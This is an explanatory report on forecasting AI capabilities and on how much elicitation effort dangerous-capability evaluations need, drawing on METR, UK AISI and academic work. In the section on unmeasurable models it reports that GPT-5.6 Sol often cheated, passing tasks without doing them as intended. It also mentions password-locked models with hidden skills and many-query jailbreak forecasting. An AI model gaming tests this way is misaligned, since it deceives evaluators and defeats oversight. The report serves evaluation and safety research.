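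Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made predictions using only the 3-billion-parameter versions, then checked those predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict when the ability would emerge using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point (the factors were 4.3 and 3.9, respectively). On questions about common sense and grammaticality, they needed models trained with about half the compute.

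Anthropic once used the same fourfold interval between tests, which is about five months of progress at average rates. That would be enough time to prepare a release decision but probably not to build new safeguards. Forecasts can reach much further once models have begun to show a skill. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted such skills for models trained with 1,000 times more compute.

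Their result gives developers another reason to fine-tune a model during an evaluation. A model that succeeds after training on a hundred examples is probably closer to succeeding without that training than one that still fails after thousands. If two developers' models both fail when prompted, one developer could therefore have much more reason than the other to worry about its next model.

The method has not yet been tested under the conditions in which a developer would need it most. Snell and colleagues predicted results they could already measure, on tasks with short answers and many training examples. Few people have hundreds of worked examples of a novel biological attack, and circulating them would be dangerous. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, and that the relationship may not hold for models with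 a different architecture or training method.

The researchers tried one harder task, a set of programming problems of which the three Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% when prompted. They forecast that models would begin to succeed at around 325 billion weights, with a range from about 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights.

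### More queries to the same model

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave when many more people use it than during the developer's tests. For example, a developer might try 1,000 ways of getting dangerous chemical information from a model and see every one fail, then release it to users who make 100,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues wanted to predict whether any of those attempts would work.

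For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model would give the harmful answer on any one attempt. These estimates are much more informative than a count of failures, because two queries that both failed once might have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. The highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. Put simply, if the probability is written as 10^−*x*, then *x* shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

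Suppose the most effective 1% of queries each succeed with probability at least 10^−6, and the most effective 0.1% with probability at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it falls to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The best query in 100,000 should then succeed about once in 60 tries, which we could not tell just from seeing 1,000 queries all fail.

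Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability that the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

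Jones and colleagues keep the model fixed and assume that later queries come from the same source as earlier ones, with no attacker learning from failures. Under these assumptions, their method can show that a negative result for the current model will stop holding over many more queries. To extend the result to a stronger successor, a developer would need to predict how the probabilities for every query change with the new model, which the method can't do.

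### How past forecasts turned out

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes forecasts about AI agents, and those forecasts can now start to be checked against actual results. The paper uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and then uses that rating to predict the model's benchmark score. On past data for 38 models, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 13 when using release dates alone.

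The study made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. The lower level used its own simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The higher level also included the best published results from other scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best scaffolds | 90% reached, simple scaffold | 90% reached, best scaffolds |
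|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

According to these forecasts, poor elicitation would make software agents look almost two years less advanced than they are. On Cybench the difference was only six months, but Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had made little effort to elicit hacking performance by then. A small gap between a developer's score and the best public score may therefore mean only that nobody has tried very hard to elicit the capability.

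The actual software scores fell between the two forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, available by January 2026, scored up to 77.6% in the public results that Guo and colleagues compiled. That is about 9 points below the forecast for the best scaffolds, although another scaffold may have done better and some of the benchmark's tasks turned out to be impossible. The 54% forecast for the simple scaffold was probably too low, since the lowest score in the same group, from the older Opus 4, was 73.2%, but it is hard to be sure because those entries did not use that scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning training, which had only just begun to change the trend.

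In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, even with a token cap that lowered their scores.

The revision makes a large difference to planning, because a safety programme designed for the slower estimate could easily finish too late. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. From there, models would reach eight-hour hacking tasks in a little over three years if the horizon doubles every eight months, and in just under two years if it doubles every 4.7 months.

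AISI had checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is narrow because it reflects uncertainty about which past models to include, not the possibility that the next model will depart from the trend, as the next two did. AISI calls the fitted curve "an imperfect model" and says it is not a prediction.

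A capability can also appear between two versions of the same model. No model had completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's two simulated network attacks, until AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's earlier negative result for Mythos Preview had become outdated without a new model launch to prompt a retest.

Forecasts based on judgement have been no more accurate. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters (people with a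 strong record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

The size of the programming miss is uncertain because GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems out of 15, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so that rate could even be the experts' 14%.

A second survey gives stronger evidence that experts underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, when the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest one METR would measure by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. METR measured Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

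A simple trend line would have been more accurate than the median expert's forecast. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months, which would have taken it from 1.5 hours to about 6 hours by the end of 2026. The median expert's forecast implied that growth would slow to a doubling every seven months. That was reasonable if progress was about to become harder, but the panel had no clear sign that it was.

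Most of these forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether a negative result still holds. However, the record is short, and surprises attract more attention than accurate forecasts. The software forecast for well-elicited agents was, if anything, too high, so doubling every estimate to correct for past caution would have made that one worse.

### A steady average and an unsteady skill

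Averages over many tests have followed a steadier course. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to place models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

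where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The calculation used no dates, but the best models' capabilities still rose in close to a straight line over time. They rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index, and in September 2026 it estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, or about 16 points a year. During the same period, hacking ability stopped following AISI's trends.

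Even the average pace of progress has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a straight line drawn early in 2024 would have predicted only about half of the later progress. Small differences in the index can also mean large differences in what a model can do. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years and converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

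Average performance across many tests can be predictable even when a particular skill is not, because errors partly cancel in the average. If 38 skills each depart from the general trend by the same typical amount, independently of one another, their average departs by only about a sixth as much, but a single dangerous skill still departs by the full amount. Pimpale and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of BIG-Bench in which David Owen could predict overall performance from training compute but not performance on individual tasks.

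Developers also train their models for particular kinds of work, which the general trend does not capture. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A company that decides to concentrate on hacking or biology could make its next model much stronger in that area without changing its index score much. The developer knows about this decision in advance and can allow for it, but an outside forecaster usually can't.

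The index is still a useful starting point. If a new model is well above the general trend, the developer has good reason to expect surprises in dangerous skills and to repeat its tests early. Being on the general trend is much weaker evidence that there will be no surprises, because a model may still be far above the trend in one field.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using public benchmarks to forecast harm more directly. Researchers would first run human uplift trials on harmful tasks or safe substitutes for them. They would then estimate how the uplift varies with the model's scores on several benchmarks:

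uplift = *β*₁ × score₁ + *β*₂ × score₂ + … + *β*ₙ × scoreₙ.

The developer would estimate each new version's uplift from its benchmark scores, and run trials with people only for spot checks and for models with a worrying estimate. This would be much quicker than running a trial for every version.

Nobody has shown that the formula works, and there is too little data yet to fit it well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing trials tend to have too few participants, lack proper control groups and measure different things. A formula fitted to weak models would also have to predict the uplift from stronger ones, whose scores lie outside the range of the data or have reached the top of the benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using it for minor new versions of a model, where this problem is smallest.

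### When the test can no longer measure the model

A trend line also requires a reliable measurement of the newest model. METR (2026) could not get one for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, passing tasks without doing them as intended. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
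|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 by the lowest estimate of its time horizon. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the two equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

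Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable for measuring how much honest work a model will do, but much less so for showing that the model lacks a capability. The run ended before anyone learned whether the model could have completed the task properly, so the result is missing, much as it is when an agent runs out of tokens. Counting the attempt as a success is no better, because finding a flaw in a test is a different skill from writing the software. Excluding the attempt avoids both errors, but doing so left METR without data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

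Besides cheating, a shortage of long tasks makes the estimates less reliable. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so the result of a single task can change the estimate greatly in that range. AISI has only six hacking tasks of eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how quickly its success rate would fall on longer ones. Both organisations can confirm that the newest models are strong, but they cannot accurately measure how far these models have moved from the trend.

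The time-horizon test revealed little about what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, so METR relied on benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. According to The Decoder, METR concluded that the model was not far above the best existing ones. This approach was sensible, but because the conclusion partly rests on the trend, it is not independent evidence for the trend. The approach would also tend to hide a leap in capabilities that happened just as the test stopped working.

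### Testing evaluators by their predictions

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities would be easier to trust if the forecasters had a record of being right. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan of GovAI proposes building such a record through prediction evaluations, in which evaluators see a model's results on one set of tests and predict its results on another before anyone runs the second set.

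He imagines a regulator that must approve high-risk models. The developer submits its test results, and the regulator prepares new tests of the same general kind with more varied inputs. The regulator describes these tests to the developer, which must predict whether the model will succeed at each task without trying them on the model. The regulator then runs the tests and checks the predictions. If they are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's broader claims about safety. It could require more testing, demand closer monitoring after release, or delay approval.

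Chan is mainly concerned with whether a model's test results carry over to new conditions, such as different prompts and tools, but the same procedure could be applied to the next model. A developer could write down the scores it expects before training ends, then publish them with the results. Anthropic's 2024 policy already asked testers for informal forecasts like these. Publishing them would let outsiders see whether the company's forecasts are often wrong, and whether they tend to be too high or too low.

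Accuracy alone can be a misleading score for a developer's forecasts. If a model fails 90% of the tasks, a developer that always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests exposing this by comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. He also considers penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates, since a developer that underestimates a model may release something dangerous. Developers might then exaggerate every forecast to avoid the heavier penalty, so he suggests judging their reasoning as well.

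It is unclear whether the extra work would be worthwhile. Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be a simpler way to gain confidence in a model, and that predictions may be equally poor whoever makes them. More testing is often the better choice for a current model, but a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. In that case, a record of earlier predictions would be one of the few ways to check how reliable the developer's forecasts are. Most of that record would still cover ordinary improvements, so it would show how well the developer predicts those, but much less about how well it would foresee a rare jump.

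## How much elicitation effort is enough

Testers can almost always raise a model's score further, so they need a rule for when to stop. They could match the effort of a plausible attacker, exceed it, or continue until the score stops rising. Which rule is adequate depends on who the attackers are and whether the developer can still act if someone later discovers that the model is more capable than the tests showed.

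### Matching, exceeding and levelling off

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) want an evaluation to find the score that a model would reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and test-time compute as a motivated bad actor would use. They leave open how much effort this takes in practice.

Barnett and Thiergart set a stricter standard. They think evaluations can assess misuse only if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Shah and colleagues consider a similar rule, that testers should put in more effort than an attacker would, but call it probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They weight effort by its quality, so a week's work by a skilled team counts for more than a week's by an amateur.

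The remaining rule, which requires no estimate of the attacker, is to raise the token budget until the capability curve levels off. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets, partly so that readers can tell a score that has almost stopped rising from one that the budget cut short. However, a flat curve shows only that more tokens no longer help with the scaffold and tools in use, which is why they describe their own results as a conservative lower bound. Testers who rely on this rule alone could stop too early, because a better scaffold might make the curve rise again.

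#### Lone attackers

Matching the effort of one person with a chatbot subscription and a few weeks may not be enough, because a popular model has many users and only one of them has to find a method that works. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of finding a prompt that brings out a dangerous capability. Testers who match one attacker's effort have a 99% chance of missing the prompt, but the chance that at least one attacker finds it is over 99.99%.

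The example exaggerates the problem, because real attackers would often try the same things. Testers should still try to match the likely attackers' combined effort, which means doing more than any one of them would. Human-bounding elicitation, in which a large red team stands in for lone attackers, follows this reasoning. When the matching rule is applied to a group of attackers, it is much closer to Barnett and Thiergart's position than it first appears.

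Testers who have fewer hours than attackers can compensate with better access. Shah and colleagues recommend this for tests of safeguards, for example by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work or by weakening them. Fine-tuning access gives testers a similar advantage in a capability test.

#### States

A state that steals a model's weights can fine-tune the model on private data and spend millions of dollars on computing. A large AI company may be able to match the state's skill in machine learning. OpenAI tried something similar with gpt-oss by assuming an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. But a company cannot know whether its effort has exceeded the state's, because the state's data and methods are secret.

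The capability curve is useful here because testers can measure it without knowing anything about the state. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at high budgets help show what well-resourced attackers could do, and scores at low budgets what attackers with little money could do. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the testers can afford, they should assume that a state could get further. If it has levelled off, they have ruled out the state doing better simply by using a larger budget, but it could still have better training data or tools.

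#### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, neither a flat curve nor a strong red team can show what people will achieve with future methods.

A developer can retest a hosted model when elicitation methods improve, and restrict or withdraw it if the new result is worrying. The original test therefore only has to allow for improvements made before the developer has retested the model and responded to the result. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the test has to allow for improvements made for as long as people might use the weights.

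Anthropic informally estimates that enhancements after training are equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute each year. At that rate, a developer that retests every six months needs to allow for a factor of about 1.7 between tests, while one that publishes the weights and expects people to use them for three years needs to allow for a factor of 27. The factor for an ageing model may be smaller, since new methods may suit newer models better. The extra danger is also smaller if attackers can soon use a stronger open model instead. But a developer that publishes the weights has to make this judgement before release and cannot correct it afterwards.

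### METR's procedure

METR tried to turn the matching rule into instructions that a small team could follow. The aim of the guidelines from METR (2024) is to estimate what moderate further effort would bring out of a model, without requiring the testers to do all of that work. METR wrote them mainly for tests of autonomous agents. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The procedure has five steps:

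1. Prepare the model. The testers fine-tune it at least to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best scaffold available, and choose the version that performs best.
2. Separate the tasks. The testers use development tasks to find and fix problems, and keep the test tasks for the final measurement.
3. Improve the agent on the development tasks, sorting its failures by how easy they are to fix.
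4. Run the test tasks and correct for any remaining failures that have an easy, general fix.
5. Check for signs of error, report the results, and add a safety margin.

The most important part is sorting the model's failures. METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. For example, the model may refuse, ask for help from a user who isn't there, or submit its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Some failures involve a trade-off, because the fix for one task may cause problems on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry may lead to more mistakes on other tasks.

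Testers can stop work on the development tasks once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of real or trade-off failure. They can also stop if they have addressed the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. On the test tasks, they leave real failures uncorrected. For a spurious failure, they fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

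The choice between these corrections can change the result considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 50 test runs, an uncorrected score of 40%, and that 12 of its 30 failures are spurious. If the testers count those 12 as successes, the score is 64%. If they repair and repeat those runs, and the agent succeeds at the same rate as in the other 38, the score is about 53%. A threshold of 60% would fall between the two corrected scores. Counting the runs as successes is quicker and more cautious, but repeating them gives a better estimate.

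#### Checking the testers' judgement

A company that wants a low score could label easily fixed failures as real limits of the model. METR therefore suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts of the test runs and check that each failure has an explanation and is in the right category. Decisions to exclude or repeat runs should never lower the total score.

Another warning sign is a low success rate on easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the testers overfitted the agent to the development tasks. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model and, ideally, on a password-locked model, which has a known hidden skill that the testers can try to recover.

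At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might still produce a large gain within a week. This is a reasonable limit on what one team can promise, but when a model has thousands of users, they could easily try 100 strategies between them and might find a gain the testers missed.

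METR's accompanying protocol adds rules for statistics and cost. If a safety argument depends on 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, METR says the whole 95% interval should lie below it. If it doesn't, the testers should either run the tasks again, with a correction for choosing when to stop, or treat the model as above the threshold.

METR's rule is that the computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it. For a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the budget would be at least $1,600. AISI's hacking runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, so under METR's rule, long tasks would get far more computing than even these unusually generous tests allowed.

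#### The margin for what remains

After measuring the score, the testers adjust it for improvements that could follow the decision being made. They allow for the extra training if the decision is to train a larger model, and for other people's fine-tuning if it is to publish the weights. METR had only rough estimates of these effects and did not recommend a general figure.

METR did offer one very cautious bound. It thought that if the protocol gave a time horizon below one hour, neither releasing the model nor scaling it up fourfold was likely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm from autonomous systems. That bound is of little use for today's leading models, since METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, calculated somewhat differently, was 11.3 hours. A developer now needs an argument for a particular margin above a much higher score, and METR's guidelines do not provide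 one.

### The UK institute's protocol

METR's guidelines explain which failures to fix, but testers also need to know whether a change has helped. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats each attempted improvement as an experiment. The researchers choose a baseline, specify the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They keep test material out of the data they use to improve the agent, and report both the changes that worked and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones.

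These precautions matter because testers who try many prompts will find one that looks good by chance. Suppose the model succeeds on half of all tasks with each of 20 prompts. If the testers try every prompt on its own sample of 50 tasks, the best will score about 63% on average, an apparent gain of 13 points, but on fresh tasks it would fall back to 50%.

Under the protocol, testers should also correct glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and try every prompting technique that might help. They can find many of these failures only by reading transcripts of what the model did. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts of the institute's own tests and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use. Even an experienced evaluator's raw scores can therefore include failures that have little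 to do with the model's ability.

UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent different kinds of attacker, who vary in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing budget. Testers could run the same tasks once with ordinary prompts and a small budget, and again with an expert team, fine-tuning and a large budget. The results would show which kinds of attacker could reach the dangerous level, instead of giving a single score for all of them.

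### The case against doing more

Heavy elicitation takes a lot of money and labour. METR hoped a small team could complete its protocol in about a month with a few million dollars, and acknowledges that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. Spending more time on one test also leaves testers less time to study other threats or improve safeguards, which is part of why Shah and colleagues doubt the value of exceeding the attacker's effort.

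The result can also be too high. Testers might dismiss real failures as spurious, train the model on material too close to the test, or give it feedback that no attacker would have. An inflated score can lead a developer to add safeguards that block useful work. Even an accurate score from an expert team may be far above what most users could achieve. For ordinary product decisions, such as whether a model can help customers reliably, typical performance is more relevant.

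*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluators may miss abilities that a model has, or may overfit their elicitation. It recommends keeping the scoring identical across models but allowing different prompts when the purpose is to find out what each model can do. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the UK, Japan and the European Union.

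The objection is strongest for a hosted model whose score is far below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the testers have good evidence that better elicitation would add at most 30 points. A model that scores 10% probably needs no further elicitation, while one that scores 45% does. But that evidence has to come from similar tasks and models, since some gains, like Project Naptime's, are far larger than 30 points.

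The right amount of effort also depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so heavy elicitation is much easier to justify before an open release than before a small update to a hosted model. Testing at several levels of effort addresses much of the concern about overstatement, because the developer can report the expert team's score without presenting it as what an ordinary user would get.

### What policies and laws require

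Developers' policies contain parts of these standards. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for something close to the best elicitation available. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. This is the right way to read a score, but it makes a single negative result a weak basis for a lasting decision, so OpenAI needs either to allow a margin above the score or to plan to test again.

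The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives such commitments more legal weight. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models that pose systemic risks. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the code's third appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (they measure what they are meant to measure), external validity (their results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can repeat them). The appendix also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misuse actors could do, so the code is closest to Google DeepMind's matching rule.

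California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to elicit capabilities "as appropriate" would be very hard to break, so this kind of law gives companies little reason to commit to a specific amount of effort.

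The same review, by SaferAI, gave the companies' frameworks a median score of 18% overall and 21% for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and the continued monitoring of models against thresholds. SaferAI points out that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even if the model has not changed. A company that adopted the best practice found in the group on every criterion would score 54% for risk treatment, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

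These grades measure written commitments, and a company may test more thoroughly than its policy requires. Still, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, it is hard to say when elicitation is sufficient, because a team that must keep the chance of missing a capability below 1% needs far more testing than one that can accept 20%.

### How far published tests lag behind

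Academic papers often report what "AI" cannot do after testing an old model with few tools. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how common this is in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers published since 2022 and used a language model to identify the systems each paper tested. They then used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest system in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

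Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the index's recent growth of about 14 points a year. The gap grew by about 4 points a year over the period. Part of the gap exists because researchers choose a cheaper model when the same company already offers a stronger one.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, but most papers don't report this, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the missing dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This makes the direction of the finding much more certain than its size, though it doesn't prove that the larger figure is wrong, because papers that report dates may be more careful in other ways too.

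In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18.4% of these gave the date of the evaluation. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 reported whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Small disadvantages in the set-up can add up. In one of the audit's illustrations, a test that loses 10% of a model's performance for each of nine separate reasons captures only 39% of it. This assumes that the losses are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge is a simplification.

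The audit measures how far the tested models were from the best available. It does not show that any paper's conclusion was wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and a newer model might fail the same medical task. Their sample consists of applied research rather than dangerous-capability evaluations, which developers usually run on their newest models, so the audit's 10-point gap can't be used to estimate how much testers miss in safety evaluations. The gap is still a good reason for a regulator to check the model and settings before relying on a published negative result.

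### What to disclose, and whom to let check it

A reader can judge a negative result only by knowing what the testers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, and METR, McFadyen and colleagues and the international network each recommend further details. Combined and applied to a dangerous-capability evaluation, their advice suggests that a developer should report:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, and whether refusals and filters were active;
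- the prompts, tools, scaffold, reasoning settings, number of attempts and any fine-tuning;
- the score at several token budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest;
- each change the testers made to the set-up, their reason for it, and its effect on the score;
- why the failed runs failed, and which failures the testers corrected;
- the attackers that the test was meant to represent, the safety margin, and what would prompt a new test.

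Some of this information could help an attacker, particularly the prompts and training data for biology. A developer can withhold those details from the public and still give them to outside evaluators. The score, the budget and the amount of effort are much less sensitive, so the developer rarely has a good reason to keep them secret.

Outside evaluators also need access to the model itself. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that companies give them, before release, at least a helpful-only version with no inference-time safeguards. Evaluators can use that version to test prompts and scaffolds, but to check a claim about what fine-tuning would reveal, they also need to be able to fine-tune the model themselves or have the company do it for them.

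METR's most useful check is to have a second team try to improve the score substantially. The developer should share its scaffold and run transcripts so that the second team can start from the best existing result. The team also needs enough time and computing to try something new. If it quickly finds a large improvement, the original elicitation was inadequate. If it doesn't, the negative result becomes more credible, though AISI considers the science too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.
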